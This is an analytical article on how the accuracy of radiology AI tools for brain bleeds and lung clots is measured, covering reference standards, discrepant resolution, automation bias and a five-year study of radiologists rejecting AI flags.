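Panels of radiologists are expensive, which limits the number of scans they can review. In *Real-world multimetric comparison of four commercial artificial intelligence solutions* (2026), three neuroradiologists set the reference standard for 436 scans. In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Performance Analysis of a Scanner-Integrated Artificial Intelligence Model*, two radiologists re-read 435 scans with access to the clinical record, the course of the illness and the final diagnosis. This information helps resolve doubts about how to read an image, but it takes time to collect.

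Tombach and colleagues set a reference standard for 2,960 scans by combining the original report with one additional radiologist's reading. This standard is more useful for judging the AI than for judging the report, because the report is part of it.

A researcher who waited for later diagnoses would have learned of only a few of the missed bleeds in the Berlin cases. Of the 29 patients whose bleeds the reports had missed, one had an MRI during the same hospital stay that revealed the bleed. Six others had new CTs after further falls, which showed that the blood was being reabsorbed. The misses were not trivial, since the neurosurgeons who reviewed the records thought that 16 of the patients would normally have spent one to three days under observation. Waiting works better for some other findings. Follow-up scans can settle disputes about lung clots, and breast screening programmes can follow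 women for years to see who develops cancer.

Pathology rarely helps with brain bleeds, since nobody operates just to confirm a small one. In cancer imaging it is the strongest evidence available. A biopsy can show that a suspicious spot was harmless, but tumours that both readers overlooked are not biopsied until they cause symptoms.

### A second radiologist who gives reasons

The British audit by Pettet and colleagues used a second radiologist's judgment as the standard. For each scan, the auditor chose one of five answers: agree with the flag, "great spot" (agree, and the bleed was subtle enough that the AI had done well to find it), disagree with the flag, agree that the scan was clear, or disagree that it was clear. There was no "uncertain" option. Auditors chose "great spot" for only two of the 96 flags they agreed with.

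Auditors who disagreed with the AI usually recorded why. Besides the 21 flags caused by motion, they attributed 15 false flags to tumours, 14 to calcified structures and 10 to veins that looked unusually dense. Aneurysms, brain swelling and a dense membrane accounted for four more, and five had no recorded explanation. A rejection with a reason is easier to check than one without. If an auditor writes that the AI flagged a meningioma (a tumour of the brain's lining), a colleague can look for it.

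Nine of the 16 bleeds that the AI missed were subarachnoid, and auditors described eight of those as small or tiny. They rated none of the 16 as significant. Several of the researchers worked for Qure.ai, the tool's maker, but the counts do not make the tool look especially good.

Only one auditor judged each scan. Auditors looked at the scan before the AI output, but a coloured outline around a supposed bleed could still have changed their minds. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence that the AI was right than agreement from someone who had never seen its output.

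Medica, the teleradiology company, already opened a discrepancy review whenever an auditor disagreed with the original report. If Pettet and colleagues had included those reviews in their analysis, they could have filled in all eight cells, using the auditor as the standard, and shown how many of the 16 bleeds the original radiologist had also missed.

### Standards that the AI has influenced

When the final report is the standard, any influence the AI had on the radiologist counts in the AI's favor. Seyam, Weikert and colleagues (2022), in *Utilization of Artificial Intelligence–based Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection on Emergent Noncontrast CT Images*, used final reports to judge a tool whose alerts appeared on the radiologists' workstations. They calculated a sensitivity of 87.2% and listed their use of the reports as a limitation.

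Suppose 100 patients have a bleed and the AI flags 80 of them, so its true sensitivity is 80%. Radiologists report all 80. If they also find the other 20, the sensitivity calculated from their reports is correct. If the lack of a flag leads them to overlook 10 of the 20, the reports contain only 90 bleeds, and the AI's sensitivity appears to be 80 out of 90, or 89%. If they overlook all 20, it appears to be 100%. The more radiologists rely on the tool, the more accurate it looks, which could persuade them to rely on it further.

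Similarly, if a radiologist accepts a false flag, it counts as a true positive when the report is used to judge the AI. Software that extracts diagnoses from reports adds its own errors, which can further distort the AI's measured accuracy, according to *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025).

Researchers can create a similar circularity without any reports if they train an AI on one set of labels and then judge the people it assists against the same set. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) tested how much this matters. Fifty-one Hungarian secondary-school students judged 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, once with AI and once without, 28 days apart. The AI had learned from the labels of a public image collection. The researchers scored the students against those labels, and again against the judgments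 of a radiologist and two trainees who had seen neither the labels nor the AI output.

AI raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when their answers were scored against the public labels. But the panel judged 23 of the 50 images too ambiguous to call. On the other 27, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, a gain that was not statistically significant in the main analysis. Most of the apparent benefit came from the ambiguous images, where students who adopted the AI's answer moved closer to the public label.

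Measured over-reliance, the share of decisions in which a student agreed with a wrong AI answer, fell from 15.6% to 7.8%. About half of the drop came from leaving out the ambiguous images, and the rest came from five images publicly labeled healthy that the panel judged diseased. The AI had also classified three of the five as diseased, so 101 decisions changed from over-reliance to correct agreement. It had classified the other two as healthy, so 51 decisions changed from correct agreement to over-reliance.

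The result also depended on what the researchers did with the ambiguous images:

| Treatment of the 23 ambiguous images | Over-reliance | Main kind |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 7.8% of decisions | Accepting a missed diagnosis (all cases) |
| Counted as healthy | 13.9% | Accepting a false alarm (247 of 354 cases) |
| Counted as diseased | 20.9% | Accepting a missed diagnosis (all 533 cases) |

The students had made the same decisions each time. Someone using the second row might try to stop readers from accepting false alarms, while someone using the third would worry only about missed disease.

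The panel was not clearly better than the public labels. Its members often disagreed about the grade of an X-ray (kappa 0.18), and Baltay and colleagues describe the panel as a competing standard. They also found no sign that the AI and the labels shared a tendency to miss disease. School students grading knee X-rays differ greatly from radiologists reading emergency scans, so the percentages are weak evidence about hospitals. But the percentages depend arithmetically on which standard is used, and that would be true for expert readers too. The choice of standard may matter less for brain bleeds than for early arthritis, since the two Danish neuroradiologists agreed on nearly every scan.

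### Comparing radiologists before and after AI

Savage, Tanwar and colleagues compared two periods in one American radiology department in *Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage* (2024), using 9,954 head CTs from 7,371 adults. From 12 May to 30 June 2021, radiologists read scans without the AI. From 30 September to 4 December, a pop-up window notified them when the AI found a suspected bleed. According to AuntMinnie's *Does AI actually improve radiologists' diagnostic performance for ICH?*, the readers were all neuroradiologists or emergency radiologists, with 24 in the first period and 25 in the second.

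| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 3,716 | 6,238 |
| Scans with a bleed | 735 (19.8%) | 1,368 (21.9%) |
| Accuracy | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| Sensitivity | 98.6% | 98.9% |
| Specificity | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Positive predictive value | 99.0% | 97.5% |
| Negative predictive value | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Mean time to report a bleed | 147.1 minutes | 149.9 minutes |

The percentages in the lower rows describe the radiologists' reports, not the AI. The researchers compared five measures of accuracy, so they required a p-value below 0.01 for each, and only specificity met that threshold (p = 0.004). AuntMinnie reports a positive predictive value of 99.7% with AI, which does not fit the other figures. That value would mean about four wrongly reported bleeds in the second period, but a specificity of 99.3% implies about 35.

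The percentages imply that radiologists wrongly reported about seven bleeds among 2,981 bleed-free scans in the first period. At that rate, they would have wrongly reported 11 or 12 among the 4,870 bleed-free scans in the second period, but the actual figure was about 23 higher. One possible explanation is that radiologists accepted false flags.

A controlled experiment makes that plausible. In *Artificial intelligence assisted reader evaluation in acute CT*, 30 readers judged 150 head CTs alone and then, at least two weeks later, with AI. Their sensitivity for bleeds rose from 84.6% to 91.6%, but specificity fell from 84.5% to 78.9%. The scans and readers were the same both times, so a change of patients or staff can't explain the drop. Only 10 of the readers were radiologists. The rest were emergency clinicians and radiographers, who may be easier to sway.

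How Savage and colleagues decided which reports were correct makes their result harder to interpret. A panel re-read every scan on which the report and the AI disagreed, and some of those on which they agreed. The researchers assumed that the shared answer was correct for the rest, according to *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools*. If a radiologist accepted a false flag, the scan would have counted as a correctly reported bleed unless the panel happened to re-read it. The panel was certain to check a false report only if the AI had not flagged the scan. Many of the 35 false reports could therefore be mistakes that radiologists made against the AI's advice.

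Separating the 35 by whether the AI flagged the scan would largely settle the question. If most were on flagged scans, the likely explanation for the fall in specificity would be that radiologists accepted false flags. If most were on unflagged scans, the fall must have some other cause, and the number of accepted false flags would remain unknown.

Even if all 35 false reports came from flags that radiologists accepted, radiologists would have rejected most of the AI's false flags. The systematic review gives the AI's own specificity as 94.3%, which would mean about 278 false flags in the second period. The 35 reports would be one in eight of these, though radiologists may also have accepted false flags that the panel never re-read.

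The periods may also have differed in ways unrelated to AI. Bleeds were slightly more common in the second. The researchers did not randomise scans or radiologists, which Diagnostic Imaging's *What a Prospective CT Study Reveals About Adjunctive AI* lists among the limitations they acknowledged.

The sensitivity figures may also leave out misses caused by reliance on the tool. Without AI, a radiologist's misses were independent of the tool's output, so the tool flagged many of them and the panel found them. With AI, a radiologist who relied on the lack of a flag would miss bleeds that the tool had also missed, and those scans would count as correct agreements. Automation bias could have increased the number of missed bleeds in the second period while the measured sensitivity stayed at 98.9%. Re-reading some agreed scans reduces this problem, but how much depends on how many the panel re-read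 and how it chose them.

Savage and colleagues suggested that AI had little to add because the radiologists were already accurate. Aidoc, the tool's maker, replied in Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times* that the AI serves as a safety net for rare cases, and that a short study at one hospital might not show the benefit. The study's results are consistent with Aidoc's reply. Radiologists missed about 10 of 735 known bleeds without AI and 15 of 1,368 with it. At the rate without AI, they would have missed about 19 of the 1,368, and a difference of four could easily be due to chance.

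### Re-reading a sample of the agreed scans

Statisticians call re-checking only the disagreements "discrepant resolution". FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* discusses it as an inappropriate practice, and the Berlin data show how it favors the AI. Judged against the original reports, the tool found 205 of 248 bleeds, a sensitivity of 82.7%. The re-reading added 29 bleeds that the tool had caught and removed 10 that it had been counted as missing, which raised its sensitivity to 87.6%. The corrections could only help the AI, because nobody re-read the scans on which it agreed with the radiologist and both might have been wrong.

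Re-reading every scan on which the radiologist and the AI agreed would solve this, but there are usually too many. The practical alternative is to re-read all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements. *Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* describes how to estimate sensitivity and specificity from this design without assuming that the two readers' errors are independent.

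Suppose both the AI and the radiologist call 9,000 scans negative. Experts re-read 500 of them at random and find two missed bleeds. The calculation is:

- share of re-read scans with a missed bleed = 2 / 500 = 0.4%
- estimated missed bleeds among all 9,000 = 0.4% × 9,000 = 36

The estimate is extrapolated from only two cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 4 to 130. But a department that reviewed only the scans on which the radiologist and the AI disagreed would have found none of these bleeds.

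Counting the bleeds that both the AI and the radiologists missed can greatly lower the radiologists' measured sensitivity. If the two together found 270 real bleeds and the radiologists reported 260 of them, the radiologists' sensitivity appears to be 96%. If both missed another 36, it falls to 260 out of 306, or 85%. Across the confidence interval for the number missed, it ranges from 65% to 95%. Finding no missed bleeds in the sample would not be conclusive, because zero in 500 scans is still compatible with as many as 66 among the 9,000.

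A department can learn more from the same number of re-reads by sampling more heavily from the scans most likely to contain a missed bleed, such as those with heavy motion, and weighting the results to match the full 9,000. Agreed positives are few enough to re-read in full (the Berlin study had only 205), and any false flags that radiologists accepted would be among them.

The experts should not see the radiologist's report or the AI output, and they should read the sampled agreements mixed in with the disagreements. If they know that the radiologist and the AI both called a scan clear, they may search it less carefully.

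When the AI and the radiologist both miss a finding, the AI may or may not have caused the radiologist's miss. One way to test this is to run the tool for a while with its results hidden from radiologists, then show them the results, and compare samples of scans from the two periods. But if the AI doubled the rate of missed bleeds from 0.2% to 0.4% among scans that both called negative, experts would have to re-read nearly 12,000 of these scans from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

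## Pulmonary embolism scans: disagreement followed over five years

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues had five years of data on the lung-clot tool they studied, enough to show how its use changed as radiologists got used to it, which a comparison of two periods of a few months each can't do. Radiologists rejected nearly 30% of the tool's flags in the first year, but only 12 or 13% by year two. They may have learned to trust a good tool or stopped checking it properly. But the software, the staff and the patients also changed over those years, and any of these changes could have lowered the rejection rate.

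### The scans and the alerts

The study covers 117,063 scans from eight sites of one academic health system, with reports signed by 389 radiologists between May 2012 and August 2024. The three largest sites did about 75% of the scans and began using the tool in August and September 2019. The other five began between July 2020 and July 2022. Doctors had ordered every scan because they suspected a clot, so the results may not apply to clots found by chance on other scans. The researchers used language-processing software to find the radiologist's diagnosis in each report. They had AI results for 53,880 of the 62,915 scans done after the rollout, and they calculated all the disagreement rates from those 53,880 scans.

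Alerts rarely arrived before the radiologist had opened the scan. When one did, the median lead was 8.8 minutes. Tests for FDA clearance can show a much longer lead. Innolitics' *BriefCase* summarises the 2019 clearance of a lung-clot tool, which may or may not be the one in the study. On 51 scans with a clot, the alert took an average of 3.9 minutes to arrive, while radiologists had taken 64.1 minutes to open the scan. In a department where radiologists open such scans within a few minutes, the same alert would save almost no time. According to AuntMinnie's *ARRS* (2026), a Yale team found no significant difference in report turnaround before and after AI triage among 484 emergency patients with serious clots.

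The timing of the alerts is less certain because the log contains about 104,000 of them (an average of 702 for each of 148 radiologists), but the AI flagged only about 5,700 of the scans in the study. Either one flagged scan could set off many alerts, or the log includes alerts about other scans. If one scan set off several alerts, the later ones would nearly always arrive after the radiologist had opened the scan, even when the first had arrived in time.

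### Two averages for the same disagreements

Multiplying the published percentages by 53,880 gives approximate counts for the four combinations:

| | Radiologist reports a clot | Radiologist reports no clot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI-positive** | 4,806 (8.9%) | 938 (1.7%) | 5,744 |
| **AI-negative** | 846 (1.6%) | 47,290 (87.8%) | 48,136 |

Radiologists rejected 938 of 5,744 flags, or 16.3%, and reported a clot on 846 of 48,136 unflagged scans, or 1.8%. The researchers also calculated both rates for each radiologist separately and then took the average, which gave 15.9% and 2.8%. The two methods nearly agree on rejected flags, but the second gives a much higher rate of findings on unflagged scans. The reason is clear once the radiologists are grouped by how many scans they read:

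| Scans read | Radiologists | Scans in total | Flags rejected | Unflagged scans with a reported clot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest | 44 | 300 | 15.9% | 5.3% |
| Second quarter | 41 | 1,620 | 14.7% | 2.4% |
| Third quarter | 42 | 10,719 | 16.6% | 1.6% |
| Most | 42 | 41,241 | 16.3% | 1.8% |

The 44 radiologists in the top row read fewer than 1% of the scans but have a quarter of the weight in the average over radiologists. A typical member of this group read seven scans. If the AI left six of them unflagged and the radiologist reported a clot on one of the six, that radiologist's rate would be 17%. The group's 5.3% probably represents only about 14 reported clots. If the group had reported about five, a rate of 1.8%, the average over all radiologists would have been 1.9% instead of 2.8%.

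Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues report that agreement with the AI, averaged across radiologists, was 84% on AI-positive scans and 97% on AI-negative ones. They conclude that radiologists accept the AI's negative results more readily than its positive ones. But a radiologist who was always right would also agree more often with the negative results, because positive results are usually more likely to be wrong.

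The share of flags a perfect reader would reject depends on the tool's accuracy at these hospitals, which the researchers did not measure. Accuracy varies widely. In *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy*, a study of 3,316 lung scans at another hospital, only two of the AI's 696 flags were false, so a perfect reader would have rejected 0.3% of them. If a tool had the accuracy reported in the 2019 clearance that Innolitics summarises, and 10% of scans showed clots, a perfect reader would reject half of its flags. A rejection rate of 16% could therefore be far too high or far too low, depending on the tool's accuracy.

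### The trend and how the sites were averaged

The share of rejected flags fell to 12 or 13%, then roughly levelled off. Findings on unflagged scans stayed at 2 to 3% throughout. Both patterns also appeared in emergency department scans alone.

The trend line is a simple average over sites, so a site with 2,625 scans counts as much as one with 47,175. It starts at the first rollout in 2019, with three sites. A fourth joined in July 2020, two more in November 2020 and another in July 2022. The researchers left out an eighth site, which had only 200 scans. If the newer sites had lower rejection rates from the start, the average would have fallen when they joined, even if nobody had changed their behaviour. Following only the three original sites and weighting them by the number of flags would avoid this problem.

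### How much radiologists really differ

The researchers ranked radiologists by rejection rate in each year. In year zero, the median radiologist rejected about 20% of flags, and the one at the 95th percentile about 65%. The median fell to zero by year five. The 95th percentile fell to 30% by year two, then rose to about 50%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues infer that large differences between radiologists persist, and suggest that the later rise may reflect radiologists returning to more independent judgement after deferring too much.

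Much of this spread could be chance. The 85 radiologists in the two lower-volume quarters read 1,920 scans between them. At the average flag rate, that means about 205 flags, or two or three per radiologist over the whole period. A radiologist with two flags can only have a rejection rate of 0%, 50% or 100%.

If identical radiologists each got five flags a year and had a 30% chance of rejecting any given flag, some would reject none and others three or four by chance alone. The table compares this spread with the spread in the study.

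| | Median radiologist | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Study, year zero | about 20% | about 65% |
| Identical radiologists, 30% chance of rejecting | 20% | 60% |
| Study, year five | 0% | about 50% |
| Identical radiologists, 12% chance of rejecting | 0% | 40% |

Identical radiologists would produce nearly the same percentiles. In practice, they don't all get five flags a year, and they surely differ somewhat, but these percentiles can't show by how much.

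Chance may also explain why the 95th percentile fell and then rose. The AI data cover five years, from August 2019 to August 2024, but there are six points, from year zero to year five, so at least one point must cover only part of a year. If the points are calendar years, both the first and the last are incomplete. Radiologists would have had fewer flags in those years, so their rates would have been more scattered.

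Differences between radiologists would be easier to detect among the busiest quarter, who had a median of 982 scans each, or about 105 flags. If they all had the same 16% chance of rejecting a flag, nearly all of their rates would fall between 9% and 23%, so a radiologist who rejected half would clearly differ from the rest.

### Gender, experience and time of day

Female radiologists rejected 11.6% of flags on average, and male radiologists 18.0% (p = 0.037). On unflagged scans, women reported clots slightly more often than men, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.42). The comparison included 45 women and 101 men. It weighted each radiologist equally, regardless of how many flags they had received, and did not adjust for where or when they worked.

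The researchers compared rejection rates by seven characteristics, which were gender, experience, scan volume, hovering over alerts, shift, weekend work and whether the scan came from the emergency department. If none of these mattered and the tests were independent, there would be a 30% chance of at least one reaching p < 0.05 and about a 4% chance of two doing so. Gender and hovering both did. At least one of the two differences may well be real, but the gender gap needs confirming elsewhere. Even if it is real, it could be because women accepted more false flags than men or because they missed fewer clots.

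Experience showed no clear pattern:

| Years since medical school | Flags rejected |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | 16.6% |
| 6–10 | 12.8% |
| 11–20 | 14.9% |
| 21 or more | 19.4% |

These differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.50). But the 39 least experienced radiologists read only 2,069 scans between them, with roughly 220 flags, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Radiologists rejected 18.5% of flags on day shifts, 16.3% in the evening and 15.4% at night. The rate was lowest at night, as would be expected if tired radiologists defer more to AI. The differences across the three shifts were not statistically significant (p = 0.12), but the data are compatible with a gap between day and night of anywhere from zero to about six percentage points. The rates were similar on weekends (17.0%) and weekdays (16.1%).

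### Looking at the alert before deciding

Radiologists could hover the cursor over an alert to see the key image. The log recorded every hover as lasting one minute, so it shows whether radiologists looked but not for how long. The researchers divided 153 radiologists into four groups by how often they hovered before signing the report.

| Alerts hovered over | Flags accepted | Flags rejected |
|---|---|---|
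| 8.3% | 80.9% | 19.1% |
| 17.8% | 87.7% | 12.3% |
| 26.3% | 90.9% | 9.1% |
| 44.5% | 80.8% | 19.2% |

Agreement was highest among radiologists who hovered moderately often (p = 0.029 across the four groups). Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the group that hovered least bypassed the alerts and relied on their own reading, while the group that hovered most examined the AI's evidence closely and found reasons to reject it. If so, radiologists with the same rejection rate could be using the tool in opposite ways.

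Radiologists may also hover over the preview because they already doubt the flag. A radiologist who sees an alert but no obvious clot has a good reason to look at the preview, so someone who happened to receive more doubtful flags would both hover more and reject more. Comparing the flags each radiologist hovered over with those the same radiologist did not would be more informative, especially if experts also judged which flags were correct.

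### What could have made the rejection rate fall

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues discuss learning, automation bias and institutional incentives as possible reasons for the fall. Changes in the tool, the staff and the patients could also have contributed. These explanations predict different changes in how often the AI flags a scan and how often radiologists report a clot.

| Explanation | Share of scans flagged | Share with a reported clot | Other prediction |
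|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | No change | Rises, with real clots | Radiologists who see more flags change faster |
| Automation bias | No change | Rises, partly with false diagnoses | Radiologists accept more false flags |
| More accurate software | Falls, if false flags become rarer | Little change | The fall follows an update |
| Better display | No change | Rises, if radiologists had overlooked flags | The fall follows a change of display |
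| Staff turnover | No change | Rises | Each radiologist's own rate stays flat |
| Case mix | Rises, if clots become more common | Rises | The rate stays flat among similar patients |
| Institutional pressure | No change | Rises | The fall follows a new policy or incentive |

Learning reduces the rejection rate only if radiologists were wrongly rejecting real clots at the start. This is plausible, since *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found in an experiment with 227 radiologists that participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight. A radiologist who began that way and then saw rejected flags turn out to be clots would sensibly accept more flags.

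But the figures by scan volume do not fit easily with learning from personal experience. The 41 radiologists in the second quarter by volume received only about four flags each over the whole period, too few to learn much about the tool, yet they rejected 14.7% of them. The busiest radiologists received over a hundred each and rejected 16.3%. The less busy radiologists might have learned from colleagues, or joined after the rate had already fallen. If neither happened, something other than practice must have lowered their rate.

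Automation bias would also make radiologists accept more flags, including false ones. It might make them look less carefully at unflagged scans too, in which case they should report fewer findings on those scans. Findings on unflagged scans held steady, so there is no sign that radiologists came to rely more on the absence of a flag. This is only weak evidence against automation bias, because people can become too ready to act on alarms without relying more on the absence of one. A direct test requires flags that are known to be wrong, as in experiments that plant errors.

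A heavier workload could encourage such deference. The average radiologist read 5.3 of these scans a month before AI and 10.4 afterwards. But ten lung scans a month are a small part of most radiologists' work, so the figures are weak evidence of how busy they were overall.

The mortality figures also can't rule out harm from over-reliance as radiologists accepted more of the AI's flags. The researchers describe mortality as roughly unchanged, and one-year mortality was stable at about 12%, but 30-day mortality rose from 4.3% to 5.1%, a difference about five times its standard error. The later period included the pandemic and a larger share of emergency patients, so there is no good reason to blame the AI for the rise.

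A software update could lower the rejection rate without any change in the radiologists. Innolitics lists a later version of the tool, cleared in 2019, with a sensitivity of 94.9%, up from 90.6%, and a specificity of 94.0%, up from 89.9%. If 10% of scans showed clots, a perfect reader would reject 50% of the earlier version's flags and 36% of the later version's. The average time to an alert also fell from 234 seconds to 78, which could lower the measured rejection rate too, since fewer flags would arrive after the radiologist had signed the report. Both versions would flag more scans than the tool in the study did, so these figures only illustrate how large the effect can be. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say that the interface improved and the core functionality stayed the same, but they do not give the tool's accuracy at different dates.

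Staff turnover was high enough to affect average disagreement. The study included 309 radiologists before the rollout, 187 after it and 389 in total, so only 107 worked in both periods. The other 80 radiologists in the AI period, or 43%, did not appear in the earlier data. If these newcomers accepted flags more readily than the people they replaced, average disagreement would fall even if no individual had changed. Following the radiologists who stayed for all five years would show whether they changed their behaviour.

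A change in the mix of patients is a less likely explanation. Emergency scans rose from 56% of all scans before AI to 75% afterwards, but radiologists rejected similar shares of flags on emergency scans (15.9%) and other scans (17.2%). Even a complete switch from other scans to emergency scans would lower the rejection rate by only about one percentage point.

A rise in the prevalence of clots also could not alone explain why the share of flags that radiologists rejected fell from 30% to 12%. At 30%, radiologists accept 2.3 flags for every one they reject, and at 12% they accept 7.3. If radiologists were always right and the tool's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the odds of a clot would have to triple, for example through a rise in prevalence from 10% of scans to 26%. In the study, the monthly share of scans with a reported clot never rose above 14%.

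Institutional pressure, including fear of liability, could make radiologists accept flags they privately doubt. In the data, this would look very much like automation bias. Knowing when any new policies took effect and asking radiologists why they accepted particular flags would help separate the two.

### Checking the fall against the number of diagnoses

When a radiologist accepts a flag instead of rejecting it, the hospital records one more diagnosis. The AI flagged 10.66% of scans, so accepting 88% of flags instead of 70% should raise the share of scans with a reported clot by:

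10.66% × (88% − 70%) = 1.9 percentage points

Findings on unflagged scans held steady, so a fall there can't have offset the increase. Yet radiologists reported clots on 10.11% of scans before the rollout and 10.25% afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −0.2 to +0.5 percentage points.

The comparison isn't exact, because the 1.9 points are the expected rise from the first year to later years, while the 10.25% also covers the first year. Over the whole AI period, radiologists accepted 83.7% of flags, 13.7 points more than in the first year. That increase should have added about 1.5 points to the diagnosis rate. The 10.25% also includes scans that had no AI result. On scans that had one, the rate was 10.5%, which is 0.4 points above the rate before AI and still much less than the expected 1.5-point rise.

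The figures are easiest to reconcile if the tool began to raise fewer false flags. The table compares this explanation with the alternative that radiologists became more willing to accept flags. In both rows, the share of flags that radiologists reject falls from 30% to 12%, and they report a clot on 157 unflagged scans in every 10,000, the study's average.

| Per 10,000 scans | Flags: first year | Flags: later | Reported clots: first year | Reported clots: later |
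|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists accept more flags | 1,066 | 1,066 | 903 | 1,095 |
| The tool raises fewer false flags | 1,274 | 1,014 | 1,049 | 1,049 |

The second row fits the nearly flat diagnosis rate better, which suggests that much of the fall came from a change in the flags. But the first row is still possible given the averages for the two periods. Suppose radiologists reported clots on 9.0% of scans in the first year and 11.0% afterwards. If about a quarter of the scans came from the first year, the average would still be 10.5%. The diagnosis rate would have had to drop by about a percentage point just as the AI arrived, and then rise by two. That seems an unlikely coincidence, but the first year included the start of the pandemic, when the number of scans fell noticeably.

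Yearly flag and diagnosis rates would largely settle whether the tool improved or radiologists began accepting more of its flags. The researchers plotted the diagnosis rate by month, and it varied between 7% and 14%, so a lasting shift of two percentage points would be hard to see. With 10,000 scans a year, the margin of error on the difference between two years would be only about 0.8 points. If the flag rate fell over the years while diagnoses stayed level, the tool had probably improved. If the flag rate stayed level while diagnoses rose, radiologists were accepting more flags, and experts could re-read a sample of the scans with accepted flags to check whether the extra diagnoses were right.

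The diagnosis rate can rise when a hospital introduces AI. *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography* compared the four months before one hospital introduced AI for clot detection with the four months after. On scans ordered for other reasons, the share with a reported clot rose from 0.35% to 0.63%. Radiologists reading those scans aren't primarily looking for clots, so they may overlook more of them, and the AI helps more than it does when the doctor already suspects a clot.

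The staggered rollout allows a stronger test, because researchers can compare sites that had the AI with sites still waiting for it in the same months. Changes that affected every site, such as the pandemic, would largely cancel out. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to use the rollout and the nearly random assignment of patients to radiologists to estimate how AI affects diagnostic skill and patients' health. So far they have published only the descriptive results, in January 2026.

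### Patients scanned again within 30 days

Of 35,896 patients whose first scan had an AI result, 1,375 (3.8%) had another scan within 30 days. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues used these second scans to see how disagreements turned out. They report percentages, which correspond to only 48 patients with an unflagged finding on the first scan and 26 with a rejected flag. (One figure caption gives a larger total of 4,095 returning patients, but the published test statistics fit these smaller numbers.)

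| First scan | Second scan: both report a clot | Second scan: neither does | Second scan: radiologist only | Second scan: AI only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unflagged finding (48)** | 7 | 26 | 15 | 0 |
| **Rejected flag (26)** | 8 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

In 26 of the 48 patients with an unflagged finding (54%), neither the radiologist nor the AI found a clot on the second scan. The first radiologist may still have been right, because patients with a diagnosed clot normally receive blood thinners, and clots often dissolve during treatment. Zhou, Yang and Liu (2025), in *Correlation between anticoagulant initiation time and thrombolysis at 30 days*, followed 205 patients at a Shanghai hospital, and in 112 of them (55%) the clot had gone after 30 days of treatment. The two percentages are close partly by chance, because patients in the American study could return at any time within the 30 days, so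 some clots would have had less time to dissolve.

In the American study, when the radiologist and the AI had both found a clot on the first scan, they both found one again in only 36% of the patients who returned. A clot that both had recognised was often gone, or no longer agreed upon, by the second scan, so a negative second scan is weak evidence that the first diagnosis was wrong.

The 15 patients in whom only the radiologist found a clot both times are also hard to classify. The AI may have missed the same clot twice, or the second radiologist may have read the earlier report, which made them more inclined to see one.

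In eight of the 26 patients with a rejected flag, both the radiologist and the AI reported a clot on the second scan. The first radiologist may have missed it, or it may have formed between the scans. In 17 others, neither found a clot, so the original flag was probably false, although a small clot can dissolve without treatment. The researchers emphasise that no patient had the same disagreement on the second scan, but with only 26 patients, the true rate could be as high as 13%.

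The patients who had a second scan weren't typical either. About 9% of those with an unflagged finding had one, compared with 3.5% of those for whom the radiologist and the AI had agreed there was no clot. Doctors presumably re-scanned patients who were still unwell or whose diagnosis they doubted.

Having experts re-read the scans would give a more direct answer. In *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy*, the AI had flagged 62 scans that radiologists had reported as free of clots, and experts found a clot on 60 of them. The head-injury study found almost the opposite for brain bleeds, where radiologists were right to reject 46 of the 47 flags they rejected. Radiologists in the five-year study were right to start accepting more flags if most of those they rejected in the first year were real clots, but if most were false, accepting more would mainly have added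 false diagnoses.

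## Experiments that show radiologists wrong AI advice

The fall in rejected flags that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recorded is hard to interpret because nobody knows which flags were false, or what the radiologists would have reported without the AI. Experimenters can find out both by choosing scans with an established diagnosis, controlling what advice radiologists see, and having them read the same scans without AI. If the radiologists make more errors with wrong advice than with none, and nothing else differs between the readings, the advice caused the extra errors.

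### What to measure

The simplest measure is the readers' error rate when they are shown wrong advice minus their error rate on the same scans without that advice.

If researchers have each reader's answer for each scan from before the reader saw the AI's advice, they can also calculate the share of correct first readings that readers changed to wrong ones after wrong advice, and the share of wrong first readings that they corrected after right advice. Researchers need both measures because a reader who ignores the AI completely is neither misled nor helped by it.

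Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 scans and wrong on 20. Two radiologists read all 100 alone and later with the AI.

| | Reader A alone | Reader A with AI | Reader B alone | Reader B with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct where the AI is right (80 scans) | 66 | 76 | 76 | 76 |
| Correct where the AI is wrong (20 scans) | 18 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Disagreements with the AI | 32 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

With the AI, both readers disagree with it on 16 scans and get 88 right, so even a department with a perfect reference standard would see no difference between them. But A switched to the AI's answer on half of the 32 scans where they had disagreed, while B never changed an answer. A's error rate on the scans where the AI was wrong rose from 10% to 40%, because A turned 6 of 18 correct readings into errors (33%). A also corrected 10 of 14 mistakes (71%). B often agrees with the AI only because B happens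 to find the same scans difficult.

The measured rate of over-reliance also depends heavily on the denominator. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomised trial, pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologists gave the same wrong answer in 93 of them. In 81 of those 93, they had also been wrong without the AI, so counting all 93 would overstate over-reliance. Wrong advice overturned a correct diagnosis in the other 12, or 0.2% of all assisted readings.

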